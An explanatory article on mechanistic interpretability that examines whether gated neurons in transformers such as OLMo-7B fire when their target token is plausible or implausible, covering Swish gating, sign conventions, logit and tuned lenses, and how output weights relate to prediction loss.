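# Do neurons in language models fire when a token is a plausible next token or an implausible one? The hypotheses and how to test them

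## How a gated neuron reads from and writes to the model

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the numbers inside the network produce those probabilities. Many of them study single neurons, which have only two or three sets of weights each. A small share of neurons, mostly in the last layers, mainly affect the score of one token, such as "again", or a few close variants, and leave the scores of most other tokens nearly unchanged.

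The weights that determine when a neuron fires do not always fit the token it promotes. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a neuron whose output weight matches "again", so one would expect it to fire where "again" makes sense, but whose input weights match the opposite of "again". They ask whether it fires when "again" is a plausible next token or an implausible one. The puzzle arises because recent models compute a neuron's output using a product of two signed numbers.

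### The residual stream and the token scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The final vector at a position is therefore the initial token vector plus the contributions of all the layers, including those of each neuron.

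A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, called a feed-forward network in many papers). Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at a position depends only on the text up to that point. The MLP, which contains the neurons, then works on each position separately. Both parts take as input a rescaled copy of the residual stream. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) gives the full formula for a common rescaling method, RMS normalization, which divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and then multiplies by a learned gain. The layer adds its result to the original vector, not to the rescaled copy. In the formulas below, x is the rescaled copy. The formulas omit the learned gain because it can be folded into the weights that multiply x, and OLMo-7B has no such gain.

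After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding direction. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its unembedding direction and the normalized vector (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Adding 1 to the score of "again" therefore multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by about 2.7.

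If a component adds a vector to the residual stream in the unembedding direction of "again", it therefore raises the score of "again", and a vector in the opposite direction, minus-"again", lowers it. Researchers measure how well two vectors line up by their cosine, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

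The unembedding matrix, normally applied after the final layer, can also be applied earlier. The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by this matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes the result as the model's prediction distribution at each layer, and credits the technique with reviving the older idea that each layer shifts the vector a little in the direction of lower prediction error. An intermediate score is not quite the same as plausibility, but it shows which tokens the residual stream favours at that layer.

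The lens also works on weight vectors, and most claims that a neuron is "about" a token rest on that use. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, multiply a weight vector by the unembedding and interpret the highest-scoring tokens as those the vector promotes and the lowest-scoring as those it suppresses. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, first center the output weight and scale it by the gain of the final normalization, because the model would apply that gain before computing scores. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, also look at the top tokens, but they identify neurons with a clear token preference by computing the cosine between the output weight and every unembedding direction. A neuron with a few extreme cosines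 and thousands near zero can be matched to a specific token or a small family of tokens.

### A neuron without a gate

A neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP. OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer and 352,256 in all. A neuron's label is usually its layer number followed by its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 31.9634 is neuron 9634 of the last layer.

In older transformers a neuron has two weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream: an input weight w_in and an output weight w_out. At every position it adds this vector to the residual stream:

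ReLU(w_in · x) · w_out

The neuron first computes the inner product of w_in with x, a single number that is large when x points along w_in. ReLU keeps this number if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The neuron then multiplies w_out by the result and adds it to the residual stream, so a negative inner product adds nothing. Researchers call the inner product "reading" from the residual stream and the addition "writing" to it.

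Such a neuron can add w_out but never subtract it. If w_out points in the direction of "again", the neuron can raise the score of "again" or leave it unchanged. To learn when it raises the score, we only need to understand one vector, w_in.

### The gate

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried a different layer, in which each neuron has a third weight vector, the gate weight w_gate. The neuron now adds

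Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^−z). Both w_gate and w_in act on the same x, and together they are the reading weights. The inner product w_gate · x is the gate reading, x_gate for short, and w_in · x is the input reading, x_in. The activation is the single number Swish(x_gate) · x_in, which multiplies w_out. Many papers and most code call w_in the "up" projection and w_out the "down" projection.

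Researchers call the whole layer SwiGLU. GEGLU, its closest relative, uses a similar curve called GELU in place of Swish and is otherwise identical.

Shazeer compared these layers in a 12-layer encoder-decoder model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer needs three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the ReLU model had a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 1.677 on held-out text. SwiGLU reached 1.636 and GEGLU 1.633. Swish without a gate did slightly worse than ReLU, at 1.683, while a layer that multiplied the two readings with no curve reached 1.648. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the multiplication, which also gives the activation its two signs. Shazeer offered no explanation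 for the gain, and six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

Many language models adopted the gated design anyway. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as still the most widely adopted gated variant, citing Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. OLMo also uses SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma models use GEGLU.

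Some models split each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports such layers even in the initial blocks, where DeepSeek-V3 had ordinary MLPs. The experts can be gated layers. For example, a test model in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) has 64 SwiGLU experts of 192 neurons each, with eight active for each token. The formula then holds for every neuron in an active expert, and neurons in idle experts add nothing.

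### The shape of Swish

Swish is also called SiLU, a name from *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017). It behaves almost like ReLU for inputs far from zero. Swish(2) is about 1.76 and Swish(4) is about 3.93, close to the input, while Swish(−10) is about −0.0005.

The two functions differ near zero. Swish is negative for every negative input. Elfwing and colleagues put its lowest value at about −0.28, for an input of about −1.28. As the input becomes more negative than that, Swish rises back towards zero. Swish(−1) is about −0.27, Swish(−2) about −0.24 and Swish(−4) about −0.07. The gate therefore lets a noticeable negative number through only when its reading is moderately negative.

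### One neuron, four sign combinations

A toy model with a residual stream of only two entries is enough to show the formula at work. Let a neuron have the weights

w_gate = (1.5, 0.5), w_in = (0.5, 1.5), w_out = (0, 1)

and suppose some token has the unembedding direction (0, 1), so that w_out points straight at it.

Suppose the residual stream is (3, 3). Its root mean square is 3, so x = (1, 1). The gate reading is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the input reading is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The activation is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52, and the neuron adds (0, 3.52), which makes the residual stream (3, 6.52). If this were the last layer, the final normalization would divide the new vector by its root mean square, about 5.08, and the token's score would rise from 1 to 1.28. The rise is much smaller than 3.52 because the normalization divides by the size of the whole vector, which the neuron has increased. In a real model,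 one neuron barely changes the length of a vector with thousands of entries, but the division still applies, so calculating the change in score from an activation requires knowing the scale.

Now suppose the weights are the same but the residual stream is (3, −3), so that x = (1, −1). The gate reading is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the input reading is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Swish(1) is about 0.73, so the activation is about −0.73. The neuron subtracts 0.73 w_out from the residual stream, which becomes (3, −3.73), and the token's score falls from −1 to −1.10.

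The two remaining sign patterns of x complete the list of sign combinations:

| Gate reading | Input reading | Swish(x_gate) | Activation | What happens to w_out | Toy neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, no upper limit | positive | added | x = (1, 1): 3.52 |
| positive | negative | positive, no upper limit | negative | subtracted | x = (1, −1): −0.73 |
| negative | positive | between −0.28 and 0 | negative | subtracted, weakly | x = (−1, 1): −0.27 |
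| negative | negative | between −0.28 and 0 | positive | added, weakly | x = (−1, −1): 0.48 |

A positive activation can arise when x lies along both reading weights or against both, and the activation alone isn't enough to tell which. "The neuron fires" is also an incomplete description, because it can mean a strong activation of either sign. If w_out lies along "again", a positive activation promotes "again" and a negative one suppresses it.

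A negative gate reading produces a weaker activation than a positive one of the same size. For any positive z, Swish(−z) equals −Swish(z) divided by e^z, so changing the gate reading from z to −z shrinks the activation by a factor of about 2.7 when z is 1, 7.4 when z is 2 and 55 when z is 4. The toy neuron's activations at x = (1, 1) and x = (−1, −1), where the readings have equal size and opposite signs, differ by the factor of 7.4.

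The activation can still be large when the gate reading is negative, because the gate contributes at most 0.28 in magnitude but the input reading has no limit. With a gate reading of −1.28 and an input reading of −6, the activation is about 1.67, more than twice the size of the toy neuron's −0.73 with an open gate. If the gate used ReLU instead of Swish, a variant that Shazeer also tried, any negative gate reading would give an activation of exactly zero.

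Many analyses have treated Swish and GELU as if they were ReLU, which ignores the cases in the lower half of the table. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, arguing that the negative side of these curves carries usable signal. Gerstner and Schütze reached a similar view by studying the "again" neuron. Its activations are small when both readings are negative, but these are the easiest to interpret.

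A negative gate reading also reverses the effect of w_in. The activation is Swish(x_gate) times x_in, so more of w_in in the residual stream raises the activation when the gate reading is positive and lowers it when the reading is negative. Oh and colleagues point out that the gate's value can be negative on average, when the gate is closed by default, and that the relation between w_in and w_out in the weights can then differ from the relation they measure on text. They therefore treat ungated models first and gated ones separately.

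### Which way round to write a neuron

Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's output the same for every input. The input reading changes sign, so the activation does too, and this cancels the sign change in the output weight when the two are multiplied. For x = (1, 1), the toy neuron's activation becomes −3.52 and its output weight becomes (0, −1), so their product is still (0, 3.52).

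Reversing w_gate changes the size of the neuron's output as well as its sign. For the same x, the gate reading goes from 2 to −2, and Swish turns 2 into 1.76 but −2 into −0.24. The neuron would then subtract 0.48 copies of w_out instead of adding 3.52. Also reversing w_in or w_out could restore the sign but not the size.

Training doesn't favour either of the two equivalent versions, so which one ends up in a model's files is arbitrary. A positive activation therefore means nothing by itself, and neither does the fact that a neuron's w_out points toward "again" rather than away from it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note that the signs of the cosines between w_gate and the other two weight vectors are also uninformative on their own. The cosine between w_in and w_out is the same in both versions.

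To remove the ambiguity, we orient every neuron so that w_gate and w_in have a non-negative cosine. If the stored weights have a negative cosine, we flip the signs of both w_in and w_out. All signs from here on follow this convention, including those taken from papers that use the other orientation. When w_gate and w_in point in roughly the same direction, their dot products with the input tend to have the same sign, so from the weights alone we would expect a positive activation. Whether positive activations are more common on real text has to be measured.

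Neuron 30.10972 of OLMo-7B illustrates the rule. In the stored weights, the cosine between w_gate and w_in is −0.45, and w_out points along minus-"when". The neuron's largest activation by magnitude in a sample of 20 million tokens is −6.14. Multiplying this negative activation by the minus-"when" direction raises "when". The reversal makes this easier to see, because the cosine becomes 0.45, w_out points along "when", and the largest activation becomes 6.14. The rule must also be applied to the "again" neuron, since the 2025 paper and *GLUScope* present it in opposite orientations.

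Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine between the two reading weights in 12 models and found most values close to zero. Neuron 29.4180 of OLMo-7B, for example, has a cosine of −0.03, so the rule bases its orientation on a value that could almost as easily have been positive. For such neurons, the rule still fixes the notation but gives no reason to expect one sign of activation over the other.

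### The token where it fires and the token it promotes

The residual stream has one vector per position, so a neuron has one activation per position. The current token is the token at the position where we measure the activation. The target token is the vocabulary token whose unembedding direction is most similar to the neuron's w_out, and it need not occur in the text.

The current token and the target token are easy to confuse because tools for inspecting neurons usually highlight the current token. For example, neuron 4.5772 of OLMo-7B activates on the current token "Egypt", and its output favours the target token "ian", as in "Egyptian". Someone might conclude that the neuron is about Egypt from the highlighted text alone, or about a suffix from the output weight alone.

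The actual next token can differ from both the current token and the neuron's target token. Suppose the text reads "The committee will meet once more" and a neuron's target token is "again". At the position of "once", the current token is "once", the target token is "again" and the actual next token is "more", although "again" was also a plausible continuation. Whether a neuron fires for plausible tokens is therefore a question about how plausible its target token is, given the text up to and including the current token. The actual next token is only partial evidence of that plausibility.

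## What the two hypotheses claim

Gerstner and Schütze ask when the "again" neuron (31.9634 in OLMo-7B) fires strongly. Its output weight suggests that it does so when "again" is a plausible next token. But its two reading weights both point in the direction opposite to "again", which suggests that it fires strongly when "again" is an implausible one.

The argument from w_out depends on training reducing the model's prediction error. Raising the score of "again" lowers that error where "again" comes next and increases it everywhere else. A neuron that did this at random positions would make the model worse, and training would tend to change it. The argument from the reading weights is simpler. The neuron's only input is x, and both of its readings are large and positive when x has a large component along minus-"again".

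The plausibility hypothesis is that the neuron promotes its target token most strongly where that token is plausible, and the implausibility hypothesis is that it does so where the token is implausible. We have to define "plausible" before we can test either one.

### Four measures of plausibility

A target token can be plausible at a position in four different senses:

- **Actual continuation:** the token comes next in the text.
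- **Final probability:** the finished model gives the token a high probability.
- **Prior score:** the residual stream just before the neuron's MLP already favours the token, according to the logit lens.
- **Reader's judgement:** a human reader would accept the token as a continuation.

These often agree, but not always. After "The committee will meet once", "again" is plausible to a reader and probably to a good model, but it doesn't count as plausible by the actual continuation, which is "more". In a list of random words such as "lamp, river, again", "again" is the actual continuation, but neither a reader nor a model would have any reason to expect it.

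Which tokens are plausible can also differ between a model and a reader. Neuron 30.10972, whose target token is "when", fires strongly on "at" in the phrase "puts you on multiple webpages at". The text continues ungrammatically with "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze found another version of the text that reads "at when", and they suspect that a program paraphrased "at once" by replacing "once" with synonyms. They think OLMo-7B was trained on such a version. If so, "when" may be a likely continuation for the model, though a reader would reject it.

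The prior score differs from the final probability because later layers keep changing the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a 12-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, which C naturally continues. The logit lens might first place C among the top 20 tokens at layer 6 and rank it first only at the last layer. For a neuron in layer 3, C would then be implausible by its prior score but plausible by its final probability. The reverse also occurs in some examples from *GLUScope*, where "again" already ranks highly before the last MLP but the model may still generate a different token.

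The arguments for the two hypotheses use different measures of plausibility. The argument from w_out concerns the actual continuation, because that is what training scores the model on. The reading weights act only on the residual stream, so the argument from them concerns the prior score. Both hypotheses can therefore be true of the same neuron. For example, suppose the earlier layers give "again" too low a score in some kind of sentence where it often comes next. A neuron that detected these cases and raised the score would fire where "again" is implausible by its prior score but plausible by the actual continuation.

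*GLUScope* shows each example up to two tokens past the point where the neuron fires, so a person judging whether "again" would fit has usually seen what came next. This probably makes the actual continuation look more plausible than it would have in advance.

### The neuron's own effect on the measure

A token's final probability is a circular measure of its plausibility, because the neuron under test has already changed it. Suppose "again" would have a probability of 5% without the neuron, and the neuron adds 1 to its score. This multiplies the odds by 2.7 and raises the probability to 12.5%. Even if the neuron fired at random positions, "again" would on average have a higher final probability where the neuron fired than elsewhere. The measure is therefore biased towards the plausibility hypothesis for a neuron that raises its target token's score, and towards the implausibility hypothesis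 for one that lowers it.

We can fix this by computing the probability without the neuron's contribution. For a neuron in the last layer, we can subtract its contribution from the final vector and recompute the scores exactly, because no later layer uses its output and the other neurons in its layer still receive the same x.

Removing a neuron in an earlier layer changes what the later layers do. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured this in a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small by removing the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction. The predicted token's score fell by only 42 to 50 percent of what those components had contributed, because the remaining components compensated for the rest. The probability after removing an early neuron therefore partly reflects this compensation.

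The prior score avoids this circularity because it depends only on computations that come before the neuron. However, the prior score and the neuron's readings are all inner products with the same vector x. If w_in pointed exactly along minus-"again", the input reading would be the prior score of "again" with its sign reversed, times a constant. We would then know from the weights alone that the reading is high where the prior score is low, so observing this would add no information.

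The actual continuation has neither problem, but it is noisy. A token with a probability of 30% fails to appear 70% of the time, so this measure needs many positions.

### Absent, or counted against

A token can be implausible because nothing in the context suggests it, or because the residual stream contains evidence against it. Gerstner and Schütze treat a direction as present in x when its inner product with x is well above zero. A token is absent when the inner product of x with its unembedding direction is close to zero. When that inner product is well below zero, the minus-token direction is present, which is evidence against the token. They interpret minus-"review", for example, as the information that "review" is not the next token.

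If "again" is merely absent, a gate weight along minus-"again" gives a reading near zero, and because Swish of zero is zero, the "again" neuron adds almost nothing. The gate opens only when there is evidence against "again". At most positions in ordinary text, "again" is implausible just because the text is about something else, so the implausibility hypothesis needs the stronger condition that there is evidence against "again".

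A negative score isn't enough to establish that condition. Adding a constant c to every score leaves all probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^c cancels:

e^(s_t + c) / Σ_j e^(s_j + c) = e^(s_t) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of −1 for "again", −2 for "more" and −6 for "door". "Again" has a probability of 73% despite its negative score. Adding 10 to all three scores makes them positive but doesn't change the probabilities. We therefore have to compare a token's reading with the readings for other tokens before treating it as evidence.

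The same point applies to weight vectors. Write u_t for the unembedding direction of token t and ū for the average over all tokens. The score of t then splits into two parts:

x · u_t = x · ū + x · (u_t − ū)

The mean unembedding direction, ū, is part of every token's direction and has no effect on the prediction. A reading weight along minus-"again" can respond to ū as well as to the part specific to "again". Centering the unembedding directions, by subtracting ū from each, removes the shared part.

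Oskin ran into a similar problem when removing components. Removal shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and all the scores inflate. Oskin therefore measured the margin, which is the token's score minus that of its strongest rival. In some models, removing a component moved the raw score and the margin in opposite directions up to 45 percent of the time. The change in log probability is an equally safe measure.

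Oskin also looked for components dedicated to suppressing a particular token. The test used a hundred pairs of positions for each model. In each pair, the last four tokens are the same, but the model confidently predicts different next tokens because the earlier context differs. On at least 95 percent of pairs, the losing token still received a net upward push, and it lost because the winner received a larger one. Removing eight of the loser's suppressors made it the top prediction on 8 to 26 percent of pairs, but the same removal would have helped any other token as much.

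This makes it less likely that models routinely store a message such as "not again" for each unlikely token. It is weaker evidence about what a single neuron reads, because Oskin studied strong rivals at the final output. The minus-"again" direction could be present in the stream even if no component specifically suppresses "again".

### How far to trust the lenses

The prior score relies on the logit lens, which works only if the earlier layer represents tokens roughly as the last layer does. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the current token. At such a layer, a neuron that responds when "again" is the current token could look like one that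 responds when "again" is the predicted next token.

The logit lens also favours some tokens regardless of context. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gives each token over many texts and compared this with the average from the model's final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A low prior score for "again" may therefore be normal for that token at that layer, so it is more useful to compare the score with the token's usual score there.

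Their alternative, the tuned lens, applies a learned linear map and adds a learned constant vector before using the unembedding. Each layer has its own map and constant, trained to match the model's final output. The tuned lens had lower bias and predicted the next token better. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions that most influenced the tuned lens from the model's residual stream. This disproportionately affected the model's own output, which suggests that the lens and the model use some of the same information.

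The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, which includes the effects of later layers and of the neuron under test. This brings back some of the circularity, so predicting the final output well doesn't make the lens a good measure of the prior score.

In early layers, the tuned lens's predictions may not reflect the context at all. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that common tokens dominate its top predictions in these layers, and concluded that this reflects real information in them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, suggests a simpler explanation. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's learned map had almost no effect, and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the added constant. A constant can encode which tokens are common, but not which are plausible in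 a given sentence. The two studies used different models, so this may not explain the earlier result.

The Claude study introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer would affect the output, averaged over 1,000 texts. In the first third of the layers, the top tokens of the three lenses almost never agreed. Between about 60 and 90 percent of the way through the layers, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens converged, while the tuned lens kept showing the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three agreed.

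The logit lens is therefore a reasonable choice for neuron 31.9634, which is in the last of 32 layers, but a poor one for the "Egypt" neuron, 4.5772, which is in layer 4. Oskin's results show that the wrong choice can be misleading in the middle of a model. When Oskin used the unembedding to describe what components write, and each layer's own representation of tokens to describe what later components read, the correlation between the two was −0.02. Using each layer's own representation for both raised the correlation to 0.28.

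Even an accurate lens shows only that information about a token can be recovered from the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that later computations may never use that information.

### Three senses of "driven by"

Someone who says that plausibility drives a neuron may be making one of three claims.

The weakest claim is co-occurrence, which means that the neuron's activation is high at positions where the target token is plausible. We can check this by running the model on text and recording the neuron's activation and the token's plausibility at each position.

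A stronger claim is that plausibility causes the activation. If so, changing the residual stream only to make it favour "again" more would change the activation. Co-occurrence doesn't establish this, because a neuron that fires on the current token "once", which "again" often follows, might be responding only to the word "once". One test is a story that begins "Once", where "upon" is a far more likely continuation than "again". If the neuron fired just as strongly there, the plausibility of "again" would not be the cause.

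The third claim is that the neuron's function is to help the model by raising the score of "again" where "again" belongs. This claim concerns the effect of the activation, whatever its cause. A neuron that responded only to "once" could still have this function if "again" followed often enough. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) similarly compares prediction and suppression neurons to motor neurons, treating them as carrying out an action rather than representing a feature of the text.

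The obvious way to test a neuron's function is to remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. If performance doesn't change, the neuron may still do useful work that other neurons can take over. On about half of the predictions where Oskin's search succeeded, the model had more than one set of components that could produce the token alone.

Both hypotheses could also be right because the argument from w_out is mainly about what a neuron does when it fires, while the argument from the reading weights is about what makes it fire.

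### Reading for or against, writing for or against

So far the neuron has been one that raises its target token. Others lower theirs, and for a neuron whose w_out lies along a minus-token direction, the target token is the one it can suppress. The same question applies to them. At any position where a neuron is active, we can ask whether the residual stream favours the target token or counts it against, and whether the neuron then raises or lowers its score. There are four possible answers:

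| | Neuron writes for the target token | Neuron writes against the target token |
|---|---|---|
| **Neuron reads for the target token** | **Reinforcing:** raises a token that the stream already favours | **Restraining:** lowers a token that the stream favours |
| **Neuron reads against the target token** | **Restoring:** raises a token that the stream counts against | **Ruling out:** lowers further a token that the stream counts against |

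Writing here means the activation times w_out, because a negative activation reverses the effect of w_out. If we measure plausibility by the prior score, the plausibility hypothesis predicts reinforcing for a neuron that raises its target token, and the implausibility hypothesis predicts restoring. For a neuron that lowers its target token, they predict restraining and ruling out, respectively.

Each of the four cases has at least one candidate neuron. In their case studies of OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze interpret one neuron as reinforcing "review", another as restoring "these", and a third, neuron 30.10972, as ruling out "when" in some contexts. They also cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which suppression neurons seemed to fire on plausible tokens.

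The cosine between w_in and w_out narrows down what a neuron does but doesn't fully determine it. A strengthening neuron's output weight points along its input weight, so when its gate reading is positive, it adds more of whatever the stream already contains in that direction. It reinforces "review" if the stream contains "review", and rules "review" out if the stream contains minus-"review". A weakening neuron does the opposite, restraining "review" in the first case and restoring it in the second. To tell which case applies, we need to know what the stream contains when the neuron fires. When the gate reading is negative, strengthening neurons act like weakening ones, and vice versa.

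### Two further answers

One neuron can behave differently depending on the signs of its two readings. The "again" neuron, for example, has w_out along its target token and both reading weights along the minus-token direction. When the stream points away from the token, both readings are positive and the neuron restores the token. When the stream points toward the token, both readings are negative but the activation is still positive, so the neuron reinforces the token, though more weakly for readings of the same size. Which behaviour matters more depends on how often each case occurs and how large the readings are, which can only be measured by running the model on text.

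The neuron may instead respond to something unrelated to its target token. If its reading weight has a cosine of 0.6 with the minus-token direction, only 36 percent of the weight's squared length lies along that direction, and the rest may matter more on real text. OLMo-7B also has about 50,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens' unembedding directions cannot all be perpendicular. A residual stream that encodes some other idea may therefore happen to point partly along minus-"again".

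The target token may even be the wrong description of what the neuron writes. Oh and colleagues found, in ungated models they trained themselves, that most neurons act through neurons in later layers that read their output, and only a few visibly change the token scores. For a neuron in the middle of such a model, the token closest to w_out may be a poor guide to both what makes it fire and what it does. A neuron in the last layer can affect the prediction only by changing the final scores, because there are no later neurons to influence.

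## Output weights and the case for plausibility

The argument that a neuron fires where its target token is plausible starts from what the neuron writes:

1. The output weight points along one token's unembedding direction, so a positive activation raises that token's score.
2. Training keeps such a neuron only if its writing improves the model's predictions.
3. Raising a token's score improves predictions where the token is likely to come next.
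4. The neuron therefore fires where its target token is plausible.

Neurons with such output weights exist. But training leaves some harmful weights in place, and raising a likely token's score doesn't always improve the prediction.

### Neurons that write toward one token

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives a way to find the prediction neurons that the argument is about, using the distribution of cosines between a neuron's output weight and all the unembedding directions. For a typical neuron, this distribution is roughly a bell curve around zero. A prediction neuron also has a few much larger positive cosines.

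Skew and kurtosis can detect this shape. Let z be a token's cosine minus the average cosine, divided by the standard deviation. The skew is the average of z³ and the kurtosis is the average of z⁴. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Because of the fourth power, a single outlier can dominate the kurtosis. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens whose cosines have a standard deviation of 0.0156, as for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If one token has a cosine of 0.6, it lies 38 standard deviations out and raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 44 and the skew from 0 to about 1.1. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

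One prediction neuron in GPT-2 medium, for example, raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. In five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onward, until the final layers, where suppression neurons were more common. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Testing the Pythia models was necessary because GPT-2, unlike them, uses one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, which might have produced the pattern by itself.

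The rise through the layers fits the plausibility hypothesis, since later layers have more information about what comes next. However, these statistics are computed only from the weights, so they can't show when a prediction neuron fires.

In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze required a kurtosis more than 231 above that of a bell curve. This threshold left 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, about 0.5% of the total. They could not separate the two groups by skew alone, because a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative. So they also used the sign of the cosine between the two reading weights to guess the activation's usual sign, and warned that this guess isn't very reliable.

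Even a neuron with a few clear outliers may not be specific to one token. Neuron 28.1921 of GPT-2 Large raises both "though" and "however", so a test that looks only for "though" would count many of its correct activations as errors. Weight vectors can also combine unrelated concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues split the gate weight of a neuron in Gemma-2-2B into several components, including one for words about time, one for negation and one for terms from interface programming. To test a component, they had a language model write 40 sentences that fit its description and 40 neutral ones, then checked whether the neuron's peak activation was higher on the first set. An output weight could be a similar mixture, with one token at the top of its ranked token list and a less obvious group further down.

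### Harmful weights that survive training

If training removed every weight that made predictions worse, we could infer that any remaining connection helps. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) tested this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model is small enough for researchers to measure how single connections affect the loss, the prediction error that training reduces, over hundreds of millions of tokens.

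Some connections run directly from an input token to the score of an output token. For the input token "IN", the largest such connection raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It probably exists because the model has 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. The model therefore can't set each connection separately, and useful connections also create unwanted ones.

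The researchers also split the model's MLP into components that are easier to interpret than neurons. One responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest output weights point toward tokens in Arabic script. These connections have little effect or are harmful, so anyone who inferred the component's purpose from its top output tokens would have been wrong. Another component responds to Chinese text, and its largest output weights point toward Chinese characters and are helpful.

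In a random sample of 7,765 connections, only 47.6% lowered the loss on average. But the great majority of the connections that changed the model's output most did lower it, and removing the 70% that changed the output least raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). The second premise is therefore fairly safe for a neuron with a large effect on the output, but a high cosine with a token doesn't show that a neuron has such an effect.

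We can also test whether whole neurons are useful by setting them to zero. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random starting points. They called a neuron universal if another copy had a neuron with closely matching activations, which was true of about 6% of neurons late in training. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the predictions substantially, but setting all the others to zero changed them very little. That effect is surprisingly small for about 94% of the neurons, and I would want to see it replicated.

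The result is relevant here because nearly all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium are prediction neurons or closely related types. But Nandan and colleagues found by far the largest effect in the first layer, where prediction neurons are rare. Their experiment supports the general idea that neurons which reappear across models are useful, but it gives much less evidence about whether a late neuron for "again" is useful.

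### When a higher score lowers the loss

The third premise is the one that needs correcting. A language model's loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If s_j is the score of token j, p_j its probability and y the actual next token, then

L = −log p_y = −s_y + log Σ_j e^(s_j)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of a token t is p_t − 1 if t is the actual next token, and p_t if it isn't. Now consider all the positions with contexts like this one, and let q_t be the share of them at which t really comes next. Averaged over those positions, the derivative is

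p_t − q_t

Raising the token's score lowers the loss if the model gives the token too little probability, and lowering the score helps if the model gives it too much. How likely the token is, q_t, isn't enough to determine which change lowers the loss.

To apply this to a neuron, let p be the probability of "again" computed without the neuron, and let the neuron then add d to the score of "again". The average change in loss is

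log(1 − p + p·e^d) − q·d

The following example is an argument from this formula. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them in a model.

| Kind of position | p, without the neuron | q, how often "again" follows | Change in loss if the score rises by 1 | Change in loss if the score falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cue | 5% | 40% | −0.318 | +0.368 |
| Already right | 40% | 40% | +0.123 | +0.109 |
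| False alarm | 40% | 5% | +0.473 | −0.241 |
| Unrelated text | 0.01% | 0.01% | +0.00007 | +0.00004 |

"Again" is equally likely to follow in the first two kinds of position, but a neuron that raises the token's score helps at a missed cue and does harm where the model was already right. At a false alarm, lowering the score helps.

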